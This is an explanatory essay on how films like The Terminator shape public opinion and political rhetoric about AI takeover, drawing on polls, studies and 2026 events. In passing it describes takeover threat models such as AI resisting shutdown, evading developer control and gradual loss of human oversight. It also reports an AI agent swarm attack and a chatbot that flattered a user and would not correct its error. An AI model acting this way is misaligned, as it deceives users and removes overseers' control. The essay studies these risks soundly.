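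Other outlets retold the anecdote without the meetings. The political scientist Daniel Drezner collected their headlines in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*. According to one, Biden "apparently" started to take AI seriously after seeing the film. The articles added nothing about the order to the Associated Press's reporting. Drezner judges the film's role "modest at best", which seems right, since it added a vivid example to work that was well under way. Reagan's film, by contrast, prompted a question that nobody else in the room had thought to ask.

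### What experiments and interviews have found

Films might influence most viewers more than they influence a president, who can ask a general to check the plot. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this in a 2018 paper, which they summarise for Good Authority. They studied autonomous weapons, which campaigners for a ban call "killer robots". Opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using pop culture to scare people.

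Carpenter and Young surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, describing the weapons to some as "killer robots" and to others in neutral terms. They also asked everyone which of a list of hit films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered this question before the questions about weapons, and the other half answered it afterwards. If thinking about *The Terminator* makes people more hostile to such weapons, the half asked about the films first should have been more opposed.

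Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition among the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter and Young conclude that most of the opposition comes from worries about the weapons themselves.

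This is good evidence that a scary label has little effect, at least for weapons. It is weaker evidence about the films, because both halves of the sample had grown up with them. The experiment could measure only the effect of one more reminder. The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is also hard to interpret, because Carpenter and Young could not randomly assign people to be fans.

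To isolate a film's effect, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others. The psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues showed one group a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and showed a control group a different film. The first group came away with a clearer understanding of what humanoid robots are, but that doesn't show whether the film made them more likely to expect a robot takeover.

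*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population, about four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had earlier drawn from stories about AI. For the fear of an uprising, the survey used the statement that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of the respondents, 44% had come across this idea in the media or in conversation, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited. On a ten-point scale of likelihood, 30% gave it one of the top three scores and 16% one of the bottom three. The statement is much milder than an uprising, because a computer could be more powerful than people without rebelling against them.

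Cave and colleagues also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, and critics blame films for this confusion of AI with robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator* and six named Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, presumably because of its title. Cave and colleagues say these numbers are too small to support any conclusion. People can also absorb an idea from films without naming the source.

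Longer interviews are better at detecting the influence of films. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students on non-technical courses in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen. For many, the first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*. One student just answered "Like the Matrix!" and assumed the interviewer would understand. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Another student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without ever having seen it.

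When the students were asked what they expected to happen, the films mattered much less. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The rest mostly saw some truth in it, much exaggerated. They typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, but the distinction between what people can picture and what they expect is useful, and most arguments about the influence of films ignore it.

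### How many people fear the end of humanity?

Concern was widespread before the latest warnings. In 2016, 36% of British people saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). In 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In October 2025, Yahoo and YouGov instead asked 1,770 American adults how likely that was (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). A poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument also asked about likelihood (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

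More polls followed Evan Hubinger's warning in September 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day and may describe the same survey. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) based its majority on a Politico poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the highest figure, 73%, at the end of the month.

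| Poll of Americans | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to become too advanced for humans to control | 63% somewhat or very likely |
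| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | The risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds see at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

The results for 2026 run from 27% to 73%, and much of that gap probably comes from differences in the questions' wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. The question about control is the closest to AI takeover, and it drew more agreement than the one about destruction in the same survey.

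These polls also show that the fear is a low priority for most people. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

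None of these results shows where the fear came from, but one comparison suggests that films did not cause its recent growth. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Both groups had the same films to watch, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps party politics or views of the companies that make AI.

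### Vivid or laughable?

People claim the films have two opposite effects. One is that they make the danger vivid. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* attributes this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging things by the examples that come to mind most easily. History has hardly any examples of a new technology that threatened everyone, so both experts and the public draw on films.

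The historian of science David Kirby gives a hopeful example in the MEL Magazine oral history. Scientists who advised on the 1998 asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking asteroids seriously, and Kirby believes they succeeded. The philosopher Toby Ord also gives the films some credit for political support for asteroid defence, but points out that a comet had recently hit Jupiter and made the news. Like *WarGames*, the films depicted a real danger.

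The other claim is that the films make the danger seem laughable. The lawmakers who hid their smiles from Reagan are an example, although the warning that amused them turned out to be correct. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots, but they infer this from their interviews and did not measure it. They found a few students who thought the films were so negative that they reacted by becoming more positive about AI.

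The evidence suggests that films make an AI disaster easier to picture, but there is little sign that they make most people either expect it or laugh at it. If films led most people to ridicule the idea, it would be hard to explain why 53% of Americans told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. The Budapest students put the danger a century or two away. A voter who does the same can believe that AI will cause extinction and still see no reason to make it an election issue, which may partly explain the poll result in The Argument.

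### A story is not evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about AI takeover, argued in a 2007 essay that films should not affect anyone's estimate of the danger. He wrote that people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI as though they were historical cases, although writers had made up every detail. He called this mistake generalising from fictional evidence.

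An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Hollywood would have made *The Terminator* whether AI takeover was easy or impossible, because studios make films they expect people to watch. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 5% before seeing the film should therefore still put it at 5% afterwards. Someone who lowers the estimate to 1% because the idea sounds like a film is wrongly treating the film as evidence.

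Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. A takeover with a robot army, a time machine and a start date of 29 August is less likely than a takeover in general, because more things have to happen. So a critic who shows that a robot army is absurd has ruled out only the takeovers that involve one.

A film can still convey real information. The method of breaking into the military computer in *WarGames* was plausible, but the evidence for that was confirmation from Willis Ware, who had helped design software for the real computer.

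### Should people who warn mention The Terminator?

Many people who warn about AI distance themselves from *The Terminator*. In a 2021 podcast, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that films in which robots come to hate humanity had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of those films will find the risk ridiculous. In 2018, the writer Sam Harris called the fear of spontaneously malicious robots a cartoon that nobody in the debate was defending. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

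A well-known post on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes all three and disagrees with them. Its pseudonymous writer, skluug, who claims no relevant expertise, thinks the case for concern needs only two claims, that people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. Skluug thinks the same two claims make the film's plot plausible. Skynet attacks to survive, not out of hatred, so its motive is close to an instrumental goal.

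skluug accepts some of the objections but thinks they miss the point. The time travel is silly, but nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is asking about time travel. The film also makes the war a fairly even fight, which a superintelligence would not allow, but that would make the real danger "worse than Terminator". Some researchers expect a more gradual loss of control, and the journalist Dylan Matthews contrasted their scenarios with the film in an article for Vox. skluug replies that Matthews misread one of them. Its author, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, had written of AI systems seeking "influence" and meant this to include control of the military.

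Skluug also argues that speakers who deny the resemblance because it is embarrassing are putting the audience's reaction ahead of the truth. They may confuse people too, because an audience that hears "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then a description of machines killing everyone will suspect that the speaker is hiding something.

skluug is right about Skynet's motive in the film, and the people quoted are wrong. But in a conversation, what the listener pictures matters more. One of the Budapest students described a bad future "like in movies" as a civil war of humans against robots, with everything in flames. A speaker who agrees that the danger is like *The Terminator* may mean a defence network that resists shutdown, while the listener may think they mean that metal skeletons are coming. Naming the part of the film that applies, as skluug does, avoids this misunderstanding, though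 it takes longer than answering yes or no.

The disagreement about tactics ought to be easier to settle, because researchers can test messages. In the closest test so far, Carpenter and Young found that the phrase "killer robots" made people neither more nor less likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Carpenter writes in a separate article that the phrase does seem to affect media coverage. If warnings about takeover work the same way, both sides are overestimating how much the comparison with the films matters to the public. That is far from certain, because a weapon that people build on purpose is easier to believe in than an AI that takes control from them. To test this directly, researchers could give one group a warning that includes an acknowledgment of its resemblance to *The Terminator*, give another group the same warning with a denial, and ask both how seriously they take it.

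## How do politicians use the charge of science fiction?

Politicians were comparing AI with films long before any government treated a takeover as a possible danger. At first they used the comparison to complain about public ignorance. In April 2018, a committee of Britain's House of Lords published *AI in the UK*, a report on how the country could lead in developing the technology. It complained that anyone who relied on popular culture and the media would picture AI as a humanoid robot. In its summary, the committee called many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". It mentioned superintelligent machines but thought the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

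*Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a blog post by the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, quotes that passage and objects to it. The writer asks what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines, and gives the physicist Stephen Hawking as an example.

In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* on 19 November 2018, Lord Suri said that films "from 'The Terminator' to the 'Avengers'" had not helped, because they showed AI getting out of control. He also mentioned Xi Jinping's pledge to overtake the United States in AI by 2025 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the leading country in AI would dominate global affairs. He thought the combination of fictional films and real statements by two presidents had made the public mistrust AI.

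### Extinction enters official speech

In 2018, politicians could call takeover unrealistic without consequence, because no government was proposing to do anything about it. That changed in 2023. On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used her annual address to the European Parliament to read out the one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk published that May. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, said in a speech on 26 October that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet.

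A week later, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that unintended problems of control were one possible cause. Kamala Harris, the US vice president, was in London for the summit and argued for a wider meaning of "existential". If an old man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, is that not existential for him? She wanted governments to treat present harms as no less urgent than the larger danger, which she did not deny.

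In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said that some "apocalyptic" warnings were exaggerated and that Britain could miss an "AI goldrush", as Silicon UK reported. The next month, peers debated a bill to create an AI regulator. LBC's *Hollywood has 'helped to fan flames of fear about AI', peers hear* (2024) describes a new version of the complaint about films, which blamed Hollywood for the fears of "engineers, computer scientists and super-geeks" as well as the public's. Mubin and colleagues found that engineers hardly ever mention the Terminator in their papers, which gives little support to the idea that experts' warnings come from films.

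### California and Paris

The first big legislative fight was in California in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to write safety plans, to be able to shut the models down, and to take reasonable care against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. These duties applied whether or not a model was conscious or had a body.

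Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, told the Financial Times that the bill created huge liabilities for "science-fiction risks". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, made a milder version of the charge in a letter to Wiener. She thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Governor Gavin Newsom drew the same distinction at a technology conference that September, and said he couldn't solve for everything.

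Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risk of their uses, and he asked for rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control.

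The next AI summit after Bletchley and Seoul took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with "Action" in its title instead of Bletchley's "Safety". Days before it opened, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, wrote in the Financial Times that governments should base AI policy on "science, not science fiction". She wrote that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness, and that policymakers who understand this can avoid being distracted by far-fetched scenarios. Her argument combines the sentience half of the preconditions argument with the claim that a machine without a will cannot want anything.

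JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. His reason differed from Li's. He said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He raised this suspicion again 19 months later.

### September 2026

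On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and announced that he was leaving the industry. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He argued that the researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

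*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the post that most people saw, in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, that is, to make such a system pursue what people intend. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that the more senior employees were generally more concerned.

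VandeHei and Allen report that critics reply that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and get regulation that suits them. VandeHei and Allen themselves think it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models, but they admit that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". That is a fair criticism of Hubinger's number, which he gave as a personal estimate without a calculation.

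The following Saturday, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had made him worry about what a more capable swarm could do. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

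Amodei had not usually sided with people who talk about doom. In January he had published an essay on the risks of AI that opened with a scene from the film *Contact*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he still complained in it about the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024, whose language reminded him of religion or science fiction. In September he explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Amodei thus had his own preconditions, which did not include consciousness or robots, and he now thought AI systems had met them.

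Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed his call. President Donald Trump, who was in Ireland that Sunday, called the people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) describes six posts he published on the subject on Monday 14 September. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster", and said the hoax was that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He compared it to the investigation into his links with Russia and to global warming. He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

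The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles. Trump assured the audience of thousands of technology executives and investors over the loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump's allies in Silicon Valley had already been calling the panic manufactured. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the election season.

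Vance supported the president with more restraint. He told reporters that AI obviously had risks, but that it felt "a little bit weird" for so many leading companies to beg the government to regulate them. He called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not say what he thought the companies hoped to gain.

Shortly afterwards, Vance compared AI to Frankenstein on a podcast, as *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports. He said that if companies are building Frankenstein, they should stop and give other companies the tools to defend themselves against it. He also said everyone he knew had told him that Amodei was earnest and was not trying to shape regulation to his own advantage, which undercuts the Trojan horse claim, at least for Amodei. *Frankenstein* is often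 called the first work of science fiction, but Vance used the comparison to move responsibility from the government to the companies, not to say that the danger was imaginary. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) treats the remark in its headline as a plan for a presidential campaign, and its summary calls the remark a "half-skeptical act".

Telling a company to stop also ignores the problem Coxon described, which is that each company believes that if it stops alone, a less careful rival will take the lead. That is why Amodei wanted governments to help the companies slow down together.

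Steven Greenhut made the plainest film comparison in a newspaper column that the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, republished as *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). Greenhut says a report on loss-of-control incidents reads like the scene just before Skynet becomes self-aware. He describes unsettling conversations with a chatbot that flattered him and then refused to correct a mistake about a book he had written. He even asked an AI agent how AI might kill everyone, and he lists its answers, which include pathogens and nuclear attacks.

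Greenhut argues that regulation would not work. Legislatures struggle to fix the computers that handle driving licences, he writes, so they have no hope of controlling systems that are a mystery even to their creators. He may be right about legislatures, but this is no reason to think a takeover won't happen. People who fear one also worry that developers do not understand what they have built.

Trump returned to the subject on 21 September. According to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026), he insisted that "robots" would not attack humans any time soon.

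### The counter-movement

Other politicians had begun to take the warnings seriously before September. In a House of Lords debate on superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026, one peer weighed the technology's potential for immense benefit against the risk of "a catastrophe for humanity". The peer thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not cooperate while Trump was president. Eight years earlier, a Lords committee had set superintelligence aside in half a sentence.

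In Washington, the reaction to Trump's posts followed party lines at first. House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, rejected a television host's suggestion that the country had sleepwalked into a crisis, saying it was running towards one, according to Raw Story's *'Cannot afford to miss this moment'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had already invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

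A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

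Some of the concern came from the right. Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired a Senate subcommittee that heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, on 30 September. Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that there was about a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs, and would depend on explanations written by AI to understand what the company was doing. His warning that people could lose control by depending on AI is much closer to Butler's machines than to Skynet.

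The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made the firmest statement of any head of government. On 30 November 2026, he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and called on other nations to adopt this as a principle. In the official announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked them to do so urgently. He wants a G20 agreement in 2027.

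The day before, Burnham had received a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and he read parts of it to the committee. The letter was cautious, as the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that evidence showed this was speeding up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could ever build better AI without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

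### Which reasons do they give?

The table groups the main statements by the reason each speaker gave for dismissing the danger, playing it down, or resisting action on it. Li is a scientist and Greenhut a columnist, but both were addressing policymakers.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lords AI committee, April 2018 | Many fears are out of kilter with reality | More mundane risks are pressing |
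| Lord Suri, November 2018 | Films have encouraged mistrust of AI | None about the machines |
| Lords communications committee, February 2024 | Some warnings are exaggerated | Britain could miss an economic opportunity |
| Zoe Lofgren, August 2024 | Existential risks are hypothetical | Harms that already exist need attention |
| Fei-Fei Li, February 2025 | Policy should avoid far-fetched scenarios | Missing preconditions |
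| JD Vance, February 2025 | Worrying about safety will not win the AI future | Company motives, and economic opportunity |
| David Sacks, September 2026 | The alarm is manufactured | Motives of the people who warn |
| Donald Trump in his posts, 14 September 2026 | AI takeover is a hoax | Company motives, and competition with China |
| Donald Trump by telephone, 14 September 2026 | The robots will not take over | None reported |
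| JD Vance to reporters, 14 September 2026 | AI has risks, but calls for regulation may be a Trojan horse | Company motives, and competition with China |
| JD Vance on a podcast, September 2026 | Anyone building Frankenstein should stop | Companies are responsible for what they build |
| Steven Greenhut, 18 September 2026 | Terminators are not coming yet | Regulators could not control AI anyway |

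Only one of the twelve statements contains the preconditions argument, and it came from a scientist, Li, who gave only the half about consciousness and will. Nobody in the table argues that AI is harmless because it lacks robots, factories or a power supply. Twelve prominent statements are not a random sample, and a search through every parliamentary debate would surely find more examples. Still, if the preconditions argument were the main reason politicians reject takeover, it should appear more than once among their best-known remarks.

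The film version of the danger appears far more often than the preconditions argument does. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, and Greenhut reported him as giving the odds that "robots" would do it. Amodei wrote about software agents, and Trump replied about robots marching into cities. Neither Trump nor Greenhut said that a takeover would require robots, but both put robots into the warning, and listeners could then reject it because they saw no such robots around them. The preconditions argument may therefore have more influence in politics than the table suggests, because an audience that pictures a metal army will fill in the argument's missing steps itself.

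Suspicion of the companies is the most common reason in the table, and it comes in two conflicting versions. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Other critics say that the companies want rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. If Trump is right about the effect of regulation, the chief executives are asking for something that would hurt them, which is some evidence that they mean what they say. The second version is more coherent, and lawmakers have good reason to check who would gain from any particular rule, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

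Competition with China is a reason for the United States not to slow AI development alone, but it does not show whether the danger of a takeover is real. If the United States did slow down alone, a Chinese developer might reach the same capabilities with less care, which is a reasonable worry even for someone who fears a takeover. But an AI system that nobody can control would be no safer if it were built in America. Trump supported his case by writing that Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to obstruct AI. Stan points out that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. The day before, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered the country's own security, though he meant threats from foreign powers, not rogue machines. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) presents the Democratic reply that the country can have stronger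 safeguards without losing the race.

### What the label does

Lawmakers normally ask how likely a danger is, how bad it would be and what it would cost to prevent. Once someone calls the danger science fiction, the person who warned of it has to prove that it belongs in the discussion. Newsom did the same thing more politely when he contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones. Some burden of proof is necessary, because otherwise any frightening story could justify a law. But nobody can demonstrate an irreversible loss of control in advance, so a government that acts only on demonstrated risks would never act on this one. Newsom seems to have recognized this problem, since he agreed in his veto message that waiting for a catastrophe was not an option.

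The AI Security Institute's letter shifts the burden of proof to developers. If there is no reliable proof that safety methods will work on more powerful systems, a government can ask developers for it before they build those systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel published in November, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and he rejects the idea that the odds are fixed. On that view, a lawmaker can ask what a given safeguard would achieve without first settling whether Hubinger's 10% is right.

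The label also makes speakers look unserious, and those who expect this choose their words accordingly. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak to the press in a way meant "to sound sensible" and express their fear in private. He is one former employee, though VandeHei and Allen heard growing alarm from dozens of people inside the companies. If Coxon is right, the calm public statements that may reassure politicians are partly a result of the ridicule. Sunak's reassurance about not losing sleep may have had a similar purpose, since it let him raise the loss of human control in a prime minister's speech without sounding as if he were describing science fiction.

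Some speakers turn the label around and say that this is no longer science fiction. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that the future they were discussing was neither science fiction nor fantasy, and had already arrived. The phrase is effective because the speaker concedes that the listener once had good reason to laugh. But it still invites comparison with films, so a listener who hears that science fiction has come true will expect robots. The Hugging Face attack involved no robots, and by Amodei's account it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

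Burnham had a more specific claim to offer the committee: the institute's finding that companies are speeding up AI development by using AI to build their next models. Anyone who doubts this can ask for the evidence, which has nothing to do with films.

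## Why do many scientists reject takeover scenarios?

People give many reasons for rejecting takeover scenarios besides AI's lack of sentience or robots. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts 35 objections into six groups: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Two of the objections, that AI can't be conscious and that it can't hurt anyone because it has no body, correspond to the preconditions argument. Both are in the technical group, along with the objections that AI is only a tool and that people can always turn it off.

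Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who considers the danger grave, so his classification is not neutral. He compares AI risk scepticism to climate change denial and says it contradicts a scientific consensus, but he means the consensus of the AI safety community, whose members have already decided the danger is worth working on. In a later survey with the same main title, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) go further and sort the objections by the type of mistake they supposedly contain, under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". The lists are still useful as an index because they separate claims about machines from claims about what people should work on first.

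| Argument | Closest group in Yampolskiy's list | What it would show if correct |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario needs too many steps | Technical | A takeover is improbable |
| It is too early to plan for one | Priorities | The work can wait |
| The warnings distract from present harms | Priorities | Attention belongs elsewhere |
| The warnings serve AI companies | Bias | The warnings are weak evidence |
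| The scenario projects founders' values onto machines | Technical | There is little reason to expect AI to seek power |
| The reasoning works like Pascal's wager | Priorities | A tiny chance of disaster shouldn't come first |

### A long chain of ifs

In 2014, Alan Winfield, a robotics engineer in Bristol, listed what would have to happen before AI became a serious problem. People would have to build an AI equal to a human. That AI would have to fully understand how it works, and then improve itself into a superintelligence. The superintelligence would have to start consuming resources, accidentally or maliciously, and people would have to fail to shut it down. Winfield called the risk improbable, though not impossible. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, quotes the list in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) and adds that a failure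 at any step would prevent the disaster.

The argument's basic mathematics is sound, because the probability of a chain of steps is the product of the probabilities of each step. If each of Winfield's five steps has a 50% chance, the chain has a 3% chance. But if each has a 90% chance, the chain has a 59% chance, so the number of steps alone is weak evidence that the chain is improbable. Each step's probability also has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A company that has built an AI as good as its own engineers will almost certainly use it to develop the next model, which makes the third step much more likely once the first has occurred.

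Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. A system can improve itself by trial and error without fully understanding how it works. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including ones that make it better at making further changes. Such results don't yet demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, according to the paper. In another route to takeover, which Kokotajlo described to the Senate, people come to depend on AI to run AI companies and lose control without any machine grabbing resources. A sceptic estimating the chance of a takeover would have to add up the chances of all the routes, and Winfield's list covers only one.

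Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy instead reply that Winfield's chain fails because AI is already harmful. That is a poor answer, since the chain was about catastrophe and Winfield could agree that AI causes smaller harms today.

Shermer also points out that no prediction of the apocalypse has come true. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so this is weak evidence about the danger, though it is a fair warning about how readily people believe such predictions. His demand for steps is harder to dismiss, because anyone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% should be able to say which steps they have in mind and how likely each one is.

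### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made the most quoted version of the argument that it is too early to worry about AI takeover. He said doing so would be "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" before anyone had set foot there. The computer scientist Michael Littman gave a better reason for waiting in 2015. He compared safety work on human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. He argued that safety depends on design, so work done before the design exists will probably be wasted.

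Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who quote this reply, add that safety methods may take longer to develop than superintelligence. If superintelligence is 30 years away and safety methods would take 40 years to develop, work on them is already urgent.

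Ng's comparison was exaggerated even by the forecasts of its time. In Müller and Bostrom's poll of experts, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Shermer wrote in 2017 that AI had developed much more slowly than predicted, leaving plenty of time to build in checks.

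Since then, the expected dates have moved closer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from autumn 2023. Together, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. They also gave a 10% chance of this by 2027. These dates are shaky, because the researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations only by 2116, 69 years later, though the two questions are close in meaning. The 13-year shift is more informative than either date because it came from asking the same question in both surveys.

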